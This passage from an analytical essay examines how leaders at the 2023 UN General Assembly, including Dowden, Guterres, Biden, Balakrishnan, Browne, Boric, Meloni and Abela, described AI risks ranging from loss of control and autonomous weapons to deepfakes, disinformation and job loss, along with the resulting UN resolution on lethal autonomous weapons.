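Dowden did not need a consensus, though. He had said that governments should prepare for both good and bad uses of AI and "insure against the latter", and people buy insurance against fires they don't expect to have. He could have said only that many leading researchers considered the risk serious and that nobody had shown they were wrong. That more modest claim answers the charge of science fiction equally well, and it is enough to justify a summit and a testing body, which cost little. It is not enough to determine how much a country should give up to reduce the risk. A decision to halt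 research or forgo a valuable industry would depend heavily on whether the chance of extinction was 10% or one in a million.

### Holding back the tide

Dowden said, "Despite the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year ..." He was almost certainly referring to the open letter that Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had published in March, which Netanyahu had dismissed four days before Dowden spoke. The letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio had signed both this letter and the extinction statement, so Dowden was relying on Bengio's authority about the danger while setting aside his advice on how to respond.

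Dowden's reason was competition. He applauded the companies' voluntary safety commitments but said "the starting gun has been fired" on a race in which companies and countries would push ahead as fast as they could. A country that paused alone would lose ground without making the world much safer, because its rivals would build the same systems slightly later. There were other good arguments against a pause in 2023. Nobody had an agreed way to check that a rival had stopped. Chips and new ideas would accumulate during a pause, so progress might jump when it ended. The most cautious laboratories were also the most likely to comply, which could put the most reckless ones in the lead.

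But Dowden said there is "no future" in which AI does not develop "at an extraordinary pace", a much stronger claim than that a pause would be difficult or unwise. Supporters of a pause replied that they were asking to stop only the largest training runs, not all work on AI. These runs need thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. The United States had restricted the sale of such chips to China in October 2022, so governments already had some control over who could train the biggest models. The letter's supporters also pointed out that countries had held back from human cloning and from altering the genes of future generations, although scientists might have pressed ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because AI offered the prospect of great profits and military power and human cloning did not, but it does show that a technology can be possible and still not be developed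 at full speed.

Dowden's two metaphors also conflict, because nobody can stop a tide, but the runners in a race can agree on rules or call it off if enough of them want to. He described AI as a race among identifiable companies and countries, some of them under British law, including Google DeepMind in London. When a senior minister in such a country says that nobody can slow AI, he makes it a little less likely that anybody will try. Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Days 4 and 5 of UNGA78* (2023) headed its account of AI on those two days "The tide that cannot be held back", without quotation marks, although Dowden had offered this as his own belief.

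The larger problem is that Dowden's alternative needs much of the cooperation he thought a pause could not get. If rival states can agree on guardrails strict enough to prevent a catastrophe, they can presumably also agree to delay a system that fails its tests. If they cannot agree on a delay, rules that develop "in parallel" have to keep up with a technology for which, as he put it, "years are days even hours". He admitted that governments "may not know where the risks lie" or how to contain them. A regulator in that position can work out the answers in time only if developers are willing to wait or somebody can make them. Dowden did not say which systems should wait or who would have the power to stop them.

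### Benefits, and British leadership

Dowden said the world should respond "equally to the opportunities and the risks", and he spent about 300 words of his speech on the benefits and slightly more on the dangers. He thought AI could supply the energy efficiency needed to "beat climate change", raise crop yields, detect pandemics and make governments more productive. He also expected it to speed up science. If researchers would one day fully understand viruses or solve the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous mathematical problems, one of them solved by 2023), he thought AI would provide some of the answers "in our lifetimes". Unlike Netanyahu, he based his hopes and his fears on the same premise, that AI could be more intelligent than people. Such a system could make discoveries that people cannot, but it would also be hard for them to control.

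Dowden exaggerated at times. He said that AI could improve or even solve "every single challenge discussed at this year's General Assembly", though he had opened with the war in Ukraine, which he said Putin could end tomorrow. He compared AI's developers to Thomas Edison before the light bulb came on and to Tim Berners-Lee "before the first email was sent", though email is about twenty years older than Berners-Lee's invention, the World Wide Web. Neither man foresaw everything that people would do with his invention, but both knew how their inventions worked. Dowden argued that AI is alarming because its developers don't know how it works.

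He was most excited that AI could be "a democratising tool, open to everyone", but he immediately added that some people would use it "for ill". He said teenagers had already hacked into bank accounts, criminals had tried to dupe voters with faked videos, and states had used AI to suppress their people. He did not address the conflict between opening AI to everyone and preventing its misuse, which is sharpest for the biological risks he wanted the summit to discuss. A model that can help any doctor understand a virus might also help someone modify it, so a government that takes the danger seriously may have to limit who can use the most capable models and for what.

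Like Netanyahu, Dowden was also promoting his country, though this doesn't prove that either man was insincere. He called Britain "uniquely placed" because of its technology companies, universities and history as the home of the Industrial Revolution. He said it mattered that "liberal, democratic countries" be the ones to build the capacity to test AI. Newsday's *Britain uses UN speech* (2023), an AP report, presented the address as a bid to lead the world's handling of AI. LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) put the danger first. UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* began with the summit and took its headline from the end of the speech, where Dowden called AI "a bracing test for the multilateral system".

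### Guterres: "more danger than we can control"

On Tuesday morning, before the debate formally opened, Guterres had said that generative AI might take people across "a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control", according to the UN's English verbatim record. Julius Caesar made civil war unavoidable when he crossed the Rubicon, a river in northern Italy, with his army in 49 BC. Guterres was therefore warning of a point of no return, which people might pass before they knew how to deal with the consequences.

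Guterres could have meant that the machines themselves would be out of control, as Netanyahu did, or that nobody could control the consequences of machines that still obey their users. The surrounding passage favours the second reading. He introduced the sentence as a warning about "threats posed to human rights by new technologies", and the dangers he then listed were inequality, hate speech, disinformation and surveillance. He said many of these were "not looming" but "already here".

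Guterres came closer to speaking of existential risk early in his address, when he said that the world faced "a host of existential threats — from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies". He did not name AI there, although few listeners would have thought of anything else, and he did not say that disruptive technologies could end humanity. In July he had told the Security Council that AI's own creators were warning of existential risk, but in September he said only that some of its developers were "calling for greater regulation". His remarks to the General Assembly show that he thought AI might become unmanageable, but they don't show that he expected it to act against human wishes.

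### Biden: humans must govern the technology

Joe Biden was the only leader from the Security Council's five permanent members to attend, according to the Government of Monaco's *Monaco takes part in the 78th session of the ONU General Assembly* (2023). He spent about 150 words on AI, which he said held "both enormous potential and enormous peril". He said the United States was working with other countries on rules to ensure that AI was safe before companies released it and that "we govern the technology, not the other way around".

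This is close to Netanyahu's warning about machines that control humans "instead of the other way around", but Biden was stating an aim, while Netanyahu was making a hedged prediction. Biden's aim suggests that he thought the danger at least possible, but he did not say how likely it was or how it might come about. He may not even have meant his words literally. A person whose loan application a computer rejects, without an explanation or an appeal, could reasonably complain that technology governs them, even if no machine had escaped human control.

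The rest of the passage is just as ambiguous. Biden wanted AI to be a tool of opportunity and not one of the "weapons of oppression", which is a worry about governments misusing it. He promised to protect Americans from AI's "most profound risk" but did not say what that risk was. In the same speech, he called climate change an "existential" threat "for all of humankind". He or his speechwriters could easily have described AI the same way. The omission suggests that his government did not want to go that far in public, though it is weaker evidence of what officials believed.

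Biden was more specific about release. Seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July that they would test their systems before releasing them. He told the Assembly that he would work on AI even with "our competitors", presumably including China. Testing before release would catch a model that gives dangerous advice to the public. It would do less about a model that caused harm inside the company before release, which also worries researchers who fear loss of control.

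### Albert II: AI among the "existential threats"

On Wednesday 20 September, Prince Albert II of Monaco used the strongest label of any of these heads of state. He called artificial intelligence one of the "existential threats" facing the world and said it had recently become very widespread. In the same sentence, he said it had "immense potential" for the Sustainable Development Goals and posed "unprecedented risks for peace and security".

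He said that attackers were already using AI against hospitals and the UN's humanitarian operations. He also asked whether a machine could decide on "life and death", a question about weapons. A cyberattack on a hospital can kill patients, and an autonomous weapon can kill many more people, but neither would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Albert II did observe that AI often outperforms people, but he drew a moral about good and bad uses rather than asking what happens when it outperforms them at everything. He probably meant "existential" in the looser sense common at the UN.

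The English wording comes from an interpreter, so single phrases may be inexact. The prince compared AI to what the interpreter called "the language of Aesop", which could be the best or the worst thing for humankind. This is evidently a mistranslation of the French word *langue*, which means both "tongue" and "language". In the story, Aesop's master sends him to buy the best food in the market, and he brings back tongues, because people teach and persuade with them. When the master asks for the worst food, Aesop buys tongues again, because people also lie and quarrel with them. "Existential threats" is less likely to be a mistranslation, because it has an exact French equivalent.

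When Monaco's government reported on the speech two weeks later, it did not mention that the prince had called AI a threat. It wrote that he had stressed human rights, the environment and "the potential offered by artificial intelligence".

### Gonsalves: a warning he apparently did not deliver

Ralph Gonsalves, the prime minister of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, wrote in the text he prepared for 23 September that the risk of human-induced disasters, from climate change, nuclear weapons and newer technologies such as AI, was "far greater today than at any time since the origin of the human species" (Gonsalves, 2023, *General Debate of the United Nations General Assembly 78th Session*). He asked what governments were doing about "these and other existential threats", and answered, "Not very much at the global level."

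But the passage is in square brackets, and Gonsalves seems to have skipped it. The United Nations' official record, *General Assembly Seventy-eighth session, 12th plenary meeting* (2023), omits it and the other bracketed passages. The brackets evidently marked what he could leave out to save time. Where the prepared text has a bracketed list of climate targets, the record shows that he instead told the Assembly, "I do not have to repeat them here."

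Gonsalves mentioned AI once, in a list of a dozen "contemporary drivers of insecurity and conflict" that also included racism, disinformation and drug trafficking. Between the oppression of women and the threat of pandemics, he listed "the seemingly uncontrollable chariots of artificial intelligence". The image suggests vehicles that their drivers cannot stop. It could mean a loss of control over machines, but it fits just as well a race between companies that no government is able to regulate. The word "seemingly" weakens the warning further.

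Digital Watch Observatory missed the difference. Its report on the day describes Gonsalves as "declaring" that the risks had reached unprecedented levels, and its *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) lists the bracketed passage among remarks on AI as a possible existential threat. Both accounts rely partly on AI tools, which may have used the prepared text, but a human reporter with an advance copy could have made the same mistake.

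The unspoken passage is still some evidence of the government's position. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines submitted the text to the UN, which posted it, so the government was willing to endorse the claim that AI is an existential threat, as nuclear weapons and climate change are. But when Gonsalves needed to save time, he cut that claim and kept his remarks on Cuba, Taiwan, Haiti and reparations for slavery. The passage's argument is also weaker than it sounds. Nuclear weapons and modern AI did not exist before the twentieth century, so the danger from them must be greater now than in the Stone Age. Gonsalves wrote that science had "compellingly" established the overall increase in danger, but he cited no evidence about AI, and no one in 2023 could reliably measure its risk.

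### Barre and Iceland's foreign minister

Hamza Abdi Barre, the prime minister of Somalia, spoke on the same Saturday. He said that new technologies such as AI "pose new and terrifying threats", but did not say what the threats were. No other leader in this group used such a frightening adjective or gave less explanation. His country was fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, so he may have been thinking of terrorists with drones or propaganda tools. He may also have heard the same warnings about superintelligence as everyone else. His statement fits either explanation, so the word "terrifying" is not enough to count him among the leaders who feared extinction or loss of control. Digital Watch Observatory's summary refers to threats that new technologies "may pose", but Barre said that they do pose them.

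Thórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörd Gylfadóttir, the foreign minister of Iceland, said that countries would have to cooperate closely because of "the very real risk" that AI would become "a tool of destruction rather than creation". The summary by Digital Watch Observatory mentions the destructive tool but omits "the very real risk", so it makes her, too, sound less emphatic than she was. She did not say what AI might destroy, but the word "tool" suggests misuse by people rather than machines acting on their own. She then spoke about state propaganda and false information that AI generates to divide societies, which supports this reading. She said that freedom of expression was for human beings and "not for programmed bots that spread hate, lies and fear".

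## Leaders who feared AI weapons and faster wars

Iceland's foreign minister, who described AI as a possible "tool of destruction", was closer to the leaders who feared AI weapons than to Dowden. These leaders saw the gravest danger as military. The catastrophe they described could happen if armed forces simply handed more of the fighting to machines that are fast and obedient but sometimes wrong. It would not require superintelligence or a machine with its own aims.

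The *UNGA Disarmament Index 2023*, from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, collects what each country said about weapons in the debate. Most of the statements concern Ukraine, nuclear arms or smuggled guns. Of the speakers the index quotes on AI, only Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, explained how the technology could cause a war.

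### From faster weapons to an unintended war

*National Statement by Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (Balakrishnan, 2023) devotes six of its 25 numbered paragraphs to AI. Balakrishnan spoke on Friday 22 September, the same day as Netanyahu and Dowden. He said that ChatGPT had caught the public's imagination, but that AI agents would soon negotiate and do business with each other and with people, who often would not know they were dealing with a machine. He then quoted Guterres's warning about crossing a Rubicon, which Guterres had made about human rights, and said it was especially true of war and peace.

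He said armed forces can deploy and trigger AI-enabled weapons "almost instantaneously", which will "dramatically reduce decision times for our leaders". On many occasions humans "may not even be in the firing loop", he said, "but we will be on the firing line". He concluded that this would "inevitably" make it more likely that unintended wars would start and that small conflicts would grow.

Balakrishnan did not say why leaders who are short of time would let machines fire. Presumably, a government that cannot decide before the missiles land must either accept the first strike or authorise a machine to respond. Once one side authorises a machine, its rival has even less time to decide and more reason to do the same.

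An imaginary crisis shows how the steps fit together. Two rival states patrol a strait with unmanned boats and keep missile batteries on shore. One night a steering fault sends one of the western state's boats towards the eastern state's coast. If people are watching the radar and the boat is slow, the eastern officers have perhaps forty minutes to respond. They hail the boat, get no answer and call their ministry, which calls the other capital. The western navy admits that it has lost a boat, and the crisis ends when the boat is towed away.

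Suppose the eastern state has let software control its battery, because the newest western missiles could destroy it within ninety seconds of launch. The boat's path resembles the attacks in the software's training data, so the software fires. The western software detects the launch but has no data showing that the target is a stray boat. It is programmed to protect the fleet by destroying the battery before a second salvo, so it does, and thirty soldiers die. Three minutes after the steering fault, aides wake both presidents and tell them the other side has attacked, and each has radar data that seems to prove it.

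In this story, each system did what its owners had bought it to do, and the war came from the way the two reacted to each other. Neither state could have discovered this in testing, because neither had access to the other's secret software. Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up in roughly half an hour. Some military analysts call the equivalent in war a "flash war". Stock exchanges now suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no one has similar authority to stop a battle.

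The early steps of Balakrishnan's argument have some support from real wars. In Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing all three airmen aboard. In the British case, the system misidentified the plane as a missile homing in on the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and a screen showing an incoming missile, so having a person "in the loop" was not much of a safeguard. Both planes belonged to the battery's own side, so the mistakes did not lead to retaliation.

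However, unmanned weapons can also make a crisis easier to stop. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. AI might also give leaders more time to think by checking satellite images in seconds. Balakrishnan's "inevitably" is therefore too strong, because the effect of AI on decision time depends on whether armed forces use it mainly to fire weapons or to check information.

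He also said that weapons "without human fingers on the trigger are already with us" and pointed to wars under way at the time. Ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles had existed for decades, but people still piloted most of the drones in Ukraine in 2023.

### The Cold War comparison

Balakrishnan said that mutually assured destruction had restrained both sides in the Cold War, although "there were several close shaves". He thought AI had increased the risks "exponentially". He must have meant this loosely, because nobody had a reliable figure for the risk before or after AI.

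His comparison is better than that word suggests. Mutually assured destruction discourages a deliberate attack, but it doesn't prevent one side from attacking because it wrongly believes the other has already struck. On 26 September 1983, forty years to the day before the 2023 debate ended, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough to question whether the warning made sense. A computer could apply the same reasoning if its programmers had thought of it beforehand.

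The two superpowers could also wait, because each had submarines that would survive a first strike and could retaliate. The batteries in the imaginary strait have no such protection. Autonomous weapons are also cheap and carry no crew, so a government may take risks with them that it would never take with nuclear missiles. For both reasons, fear of the consequences may restrain leaders less than it did in the Cold War.

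After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, said on the same Friday as Balakrishnan that the great powers needed to build such guardrails again, though she was speaking about ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons, not AI. A direct line is little use in a crisis that lasts three minutes, so precautions against a flash war would have to be in place beforehand. For example, rivals could agree to keep unmanned boats a fixed distance from each other's coasts, or to program their systems to hold fire when a contact is ambiguous. The distance is easy to check from outside, but the programming is not, because a navy can change its software in an afternoon. Balakrishnan asked for "oversight of such systems" and a dialogue at the UN that included every country, but he did not say what the oversight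 should consist of.

Ranil Wickremesinghe, the president of Sri Lanka, had given the most extreme warning the day before. He said nuclear conflict was again under open discussion, "potentially and apocalyptically triggered by autonomous control", according to Reaching Critical Will. He did not explain how that would happen. Of the outcomes these leaders mentioned, only a full nuclear war might count as an existential risk in the strict sense, and a drone war across a strait would have to escalate into one to qualify.

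### Zelenskyy: trained for combat first

Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whose country was fighting the largest drone war in history, mentioned AI in only one sentence of his speech on Tuesday 19 September. He said AI "could be trained to combat well" before it learned to help humanity, according to the text on the Ukrainian president's website. He had just spoken of drones and cyberspace, and he then thanked God that people had not yet learned to use the climate as a weapon.

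By 2023 AI was already assisting radiologists and had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, so he was wrong if he meant that it was not yet helping anyone. His claim is easier to defend if he meant that war speeds up the development of military AI. Governments at war spend freely and accept failures that a hospital could not, and each day at the front produces video that engineers can use to train software to recognise targets. Jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that can finish an attack by itself becomes much more valuable if the enemy can cut the radio link to its pilot.

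These pressures affected Ukraine as well as Russia, and Zelenskyy did not mention Ukraine's own work on such drones. He was blunter in September 2025, when he told the Assembly that drones would soon be attacking people "all by themselves", with nobody involved "except the few who control AI systems", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race and AI war* (2025). He also asked for global rules on AI in weapons and called them as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear arms, according to UNN's *Global rules on AI use in various types of weapons are needed*. A country can build a weapon and ask for rules against it without hypocrisy, as long as the rules would also bind its enemy. But this means the countries with the most experience of these weapons are the least able to give them up first.

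### Browne: autonomous weapons in criminal hands

Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, told the Assembly on Friday that he was "even more alarmed" that autonomous weapons might reach organised criminals than he was about the illegal guns already in the Caribbean. He said those guns were responsible for much of the region's homicide rate of 15.1 per 100,000 people, nearly three times the world average. No Caribbean country makes a gun or a bullet, he said, and most of the weapons are smuggled in from the United States. He described a drone with facial recognition that finds a particular person, kills them and leaves undetected, and said "this isn't the plot of a dystopian novel", according to the United Nations press summary.

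Others in the Caribbean had already raised his concern. On 6 September, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration calling for a binding agreement with both prohibitions and regulations (CARICOM, 2023). A column in Barbados Today urged every Caribbean leader to repeat the call in New York and warned of police "overwhelmed by criminals armed with autonomous weapons". When the leaders of Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago spoke about weapons, they discussed only ordinary guns.

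Browne's scenario needed less new technology than anyone else's. Small drones and facial recognition were on sale in 2023, and Mexican cartels had already dropped explosives from manually piloted drones. An autonomous drone would let the killer stay far away and leave police no radio signal to jam or trace.

His remedy, a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, fits the problem less well because gangs would not sign it. The best reply is that gangs don't make their own guns, so a ban that stopped factories from making autonomous weapons would leave fewer for smugglers to supply. That argument works for military drones, but it is much weaker for a drone that someone assembles from a hobby aircraft and free software.

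Guterres had proposed the 2026 date in July in a policy paper called *A New Agenda for Peace*. He wanted to ban only the weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and he wanted states to regulate the rest, although Browne described the proposal as a prohibition.

### Germany, the Holy See and the sponsors of a resolution

Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, said after a passage on access to AI that countries "should also talk about common rules" for the possible use of generative AI as a weapon. The word "generative" is odd here, because drones that recognise targets do not need generative AI. He may have been thinking of propaganda, malicious software or chatbots that help to plan attacks. These are not physical weapons, and talks on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

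Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, in effect the Holy See's foreign minister, asked for more than the other leaders. On the last day of the debate, he called for negotiations on a legally binding agreement and for a moratorium on autonomous weapons until those negotiations finished, according to Reaching Critical Will. Without a moratorium, states can deploy the weapons during long negotiations and then have a reason to protect them.

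Gallagher gave a moral reason, saying that only human beings are "truly capable of seeing and judging the ethical impact of ...". Improving the machines would not refute this argument, because it does not depend on how often they make mistakes. But a frightened or vengeful soldier may kill civilians whom a well-designed machine would spare. Anyone who accepts Gallagher's argument has to be willing to keep humans in charge even if more people die as a result, or else show that this would not happen. Balakrishnan's argument avoids this difficulty, since a weapon that never hits the wrong person could still start a war too quickly for anyone to stop.

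Nanaia Mahuta of New Zealand wanted "international rules and limits" on autonomous weapons and warned of "catastrophic harm" if states left the military use of new technologies unchecked. Enrique Manalo of the Philippines said his country was working on rules and would host a regional meeting in December. Arnoldo André Tinoco, Costa Rica's foreign minister, announced that Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico would submit a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly that autumn. He linked it to a communiqué that more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries had issued in Costa Rica in February. Reaching Critical Will found nothing on the subject in the speeches of Austria or Mexico.

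### Agreement and disagreement with Netanyahu

Netanyahu's warning of "AI-driven wars" belongs with these. The "runaway chain of events" he described in Fremont fits the crisis in the strait fairly well. He hoped that fear of "mutually assured chaos" would lead the great powers to agree on rules, but that fear would not prevent a war that nobody had decided to start.

Netanyahu thought that machines which controlled humans would be an even greater threat than war. Balakrishnan, Browne and Gallagher did not raise that possibility. The two dangers overlap somewhat, because the presidents in the imaginary crisis have also lost control, in that their weapons have started a war neither of them wanted. But the presidents can still switch the weapons off, and the weapons will not resist. Better tests for misalignment would do little for them, and slower weapons and agreed distances would help more.

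The leaders disagreed more about remedies. Netanyahu appealed to the leading nations and proposed no treaty, while Browne, Gallagher and Tinoco wanted all states to negotiate the rules. Israel's position soon became clear through the resolution that Tinoco had announced.

### The resolution and the 2026 target

Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Austria submitted the draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons with 42 co-sponsors, and that the First Committee, where all member states deal with disarmament, approved it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Egypt said that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Most of the fall in support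 came from delegations that missed the second vote. Russia and India voted against the resolution, while China and Israel abstained. Human Rights Watch lists China, India and Israel among the states that invest heavily in military AI.

In the resolution, the Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons could set off an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to groups outside any state's control, which covers much of what Balakrishnan and Browne had feared. It asked Guterres to collect governments' views and report back within a year, but it did not ban anything or open negotiations. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a second resolution that added consultations in New York.

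The main talks were in Geneva, under a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The Assembly needs only a majority, but the states that matter most may not join a treaty agreed that way. Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether that is worse than deadlock. The 1997 ban on landmines, which states negotiated outside the convention, is evidence for both sides. Production and use fell sharply although the United States, Russia and China never joined, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all afraid of Russia, decided to leave.

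In November 2023 the Geneva members told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts' mandate ran until the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The United States and Russia both resisted binding rules. Browne and Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify one after the experts finished.

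A binding text would also be hard to enforce. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack can look identical to one that does not, and the difference may be one line of software. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check whether drones need approval, they would have to trust a government's word or read code that armies do not want to show. Requiring a person to approve each attack would not by itself give that person time to think, as the crew of the Patriot battery found in 2003.

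## Leaders who spoke of development, inequality and harms already present

On 20 September, Gabriel Boric, the president of Chile, told the Assembly about a recent case in a Spanish town, where a mother had reported boys who used AI to "undress" the girls in their class. He said the boys had violated the girls' privacy and even their right to be persons, according to the Spanish text of his speech, *El Presidente de la República Gabriel Boric Font interviene ante la Asamblea* (Boric, 2023).

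Boric and several other leaders were most concerned about social harms, some of them already visible. Others, mostly from poorer countries, wanted to make sure they got their share of the technology. Neither concern depends on superintelligence or on a war that starts too fast for anyone to stop.

### Fake images, false news and human rights

The English interpreter said that the mother in Boric's story had gone to the police "a few hours ago" about pictures of her daughter, but the Spanish text has *hace poco* (recently) and refers to several girls. Boric almost certainly meant the case in Almendralejo, where more than 20 girls, some as young as 11, learned that month that boys had made fake nude pictures of them from ordinary photographs. In 2024 a youth court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation.

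The boys needed only a phone, an app and some photographs. The app worked as they intended, so better alignment with its users' wishes would not have protected the girls. Some of the boys were under 14, too young to prosecute in Spain, which is a good reason to hold the makers of such apps responsible as well as the users. Boric asked for an ethical framework that states would agree on, but did not go into these details.

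He also worried that AI would deepen inequalities between and within countries. He compared the change only to the Industrial Revolution and, like Netanyahu and Dowden, promoted his own country, saying that Chile could become a model for Latin America in AI. According to the United Nations summary of his 2024 speech, he added that AI "reproduces prejudices and stereotypes" because of biases in its data. For example, a program trained on a company's past hiring decisions may favour the kind of person the company used to hire.

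Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more concerned about public life. "Our democracy cannot survive if we do not have the same facts", she said in *Address to the 78th United Nations General Assembly* (Mottley, 2023). Voters can settle a disagreement about a tax at an election, but an election settles much less if they can't agree on whether the government has raised the tax. Mottley said that invented news appeared almost daily and people acted on it without considering whether it was true.

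Mottley did not explain what AI adds to this. With AI, anyone can now imitate a politician's voice in a few minutes. Once voters know that any recording could be fake, a politician can also dismiss a genuine one. But people tend to believe false news when it fits what they already think, and there was plenty of it before 2023, so more of it may change fewer minds than she feared.

Slovakia told the Assembly that new technology could "trigger the destruction of our democratic way of life", according to Digital Watch Observatory. Within days, just before the Slovak election of 30 September, a fake recording spread online in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

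Nataša Pirc Musar, the president of Slovenia and a lawyer who had spent ten years as the country's information commissioner, also saw disinformation as the chief danger. In *Statement by H.E. Ms Nataša Pirc Musar*, she called it "the key menace of our time". She blamed "snack news" and an economy that competes for people's attention, and said people disagree about facts because they no longer trust any account of them. She wanted large technology companies to take more responsibility for what they publish, on the principle that what is unacceptable offline should also be unacceptable online.

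She said that AI could be both useful and dangerous. She proposed an approach based on human rights that would cover a technology from its design to its "decline". For a program that decides who gets a loan, this might mean that the bank has permission to use people's data, checks that the program does not reject women unfairly, lets a refused customer appeal to a person, and deletes the data when it retires the program. The approach has the advantage that courts and laws on privacy and discrimination already exist. It works best when someone can show that a system has wronged them. It is harder to apply to a gradual loss of trust, which leaves everyone slightly worse off but gives no one a legal case.

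Pirc Musar warned that "we will extinguish ourselves as a civilization" if states kept putting their own interests ahead of global problems in general. She discussed "the pitfalls of the digital age" as one of four such problems, along with climate change, Security Council reform and gender equality. She called climate change "the greatest challenge of our time".

### Meloni and the replacement of the intellect

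Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister of Italy, spoke after Boric on Wednesday evening. She said that progress used to improve what people could do but now threatened to replace them. Earlier machines, she said, took over physical work and left people free for intellectual work and organisation, but now "the human intellect risks being replaced", according to the English interpretation. She said the effects on the job market could be "devastating", and that more and more people would "no longer be necessary" in a world where a few held the power and wealth.

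Meloni's argument depends on workers having no better jobs to move into if machines take over office work. In the past, a farm labourer who lost work to a tractor could, with luck, find a factory job, and the labourer's grandchildren could work in an office. The usual objection is that automation often removes tasks without removing jobs. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines from the 1970s onwards, yet the number of bank tellers grew for decades, because branches became cheaper to run and tellers spent more time selling other services.

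But a cash machine only handles cash. If a machine could also sell loans, answer complaints and learn any new task the bank gave it, the bank would have little reason to keep the teller. So the dispute is largely about whether AI will do some mental work or nearly all of it. No system in 2023 could do nearly all of it, and AI had not yet caused mass unemployment. Meloni feared a social harm, but a future one, and its worst version depends on the same kind of advanced AI that worried Dowden.

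The second part of her argument was about who would gain. When a company replaces its staff with software, the money it used to pay in wages goes partly to lower prices, partly to its owners and partly to whoever sells the software. A government can tax those gains and share them out, as Netanyahu had suggested in Fremont. But workers have influence partly because employers need them and they can refuse to work. People whose work nobody needs cannot strike, so they may find it harder to make a government share the gains.

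This brings Meloni closer to the fear of losing control than she may have intended. Tegmark's warning in Fremont that people might give up control voluntarily also started from companies replacing their workers. Meloni said that technology must serve humanity "and not vice versa", and she wanted global mechanisms to ensure this. Her remark resembles Biden's about governing the technology. In her account, a few people would end up with power over everyone else, but she did not suggest that machines would resist people. Argentina also said that robots and AI would force countries to rethink education, production and the preservation of work, according to Digital Watch Observatory.

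### Was Abela dismissive?

Robert Abela, the prime minister of Malta, spoke on Friday 22 September, the same day as Netanyahu. *Speech by Prime Minister of Malta Robert Abela* (Abela, 2023) includes about 300 words on AI. He complained of "lurid media headlines about the 'Machines Taking Over'", which he said spread fear about jobs and about human effort becoming obsolete. He wanted leaders to harness AI for the public good, "not fear it as a coming catastrophe". One compiler of the week's remarks on AI called Malta "completely dismissive", at the opposite end of the scale from Israel and Britain.

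Digital Watch Observatory read the same passage in almost the opposite way. Under the heading "Existential threat?", it quotes Abela's remark that "it can often seem like society has lost control" and that the technology is in charge. The same section includes Netanyahu's remarks on self-taught machines and Dowden's on frontier AI.

Abela spoke of AI as a source of anxiety, not as an existential threat. He brought it up just after describing Malta's mental health helpline. He said that fear of the future was one of the main causes of mental health worries and that technology was one of the things people feared most. When he said that society can "seem" to have lost control, he was describing a feeling he wanted to relieve. He treated the headlines about machines taking over as being about jobs, so he never addressed the possibility Netanyahu had raised that morning, that machines could control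 people.

It is therefore fair to call his treatment of the idea of a takeover "dismissive." He gave no reason to think the fear was mistaken, since a lurid headline can still be right, and he did not mention the researchers who shared it.

It is an unfair description of Abela's overall attitude to AI, and the word "completely" makes it more so. He said that AI would have a huge impact on every part of society and that the impact could be good "if as leaders we take the right decisions", which implies that the wrong decisions could make it bad. He said that making AI a "global good" would take "global action", that Malta supported more international cooperation, and that failing to work together was not an option. He would hardly have called for this if he thought AI posed no serious problem. He also urged other countries to help narrow the digital divide within and between countries.

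Abela returned to the subject a week later, when Malta hosted a summit of the European Union's nine Mediterranean members. In *Address by Prime Minister Robert Abela at the EU MED9 Summit*, he said he had wanted the region's digital ministers to meet about "the coming Artificial Intelligence revolution". He described this and climate change as the two most fundamental changes facing societies, and again spoke of citizens' "sense of loss of control".

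Abela's optimism was mostly about public services. Malta had six pilot projects, in areas ranging from healthcare to traffic management, and he offered them as proof that a government can take charge of AI. A government's control over a program that times traffic lights tells us little about whether anyone could control a system much more capable than people. MaltaToday's *Malta calls on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine* accurately summed up the passage as encouraging UN leaders "not to fear AI", though readers might not have guessed from this that he also called for global action.

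### Access and fair shares

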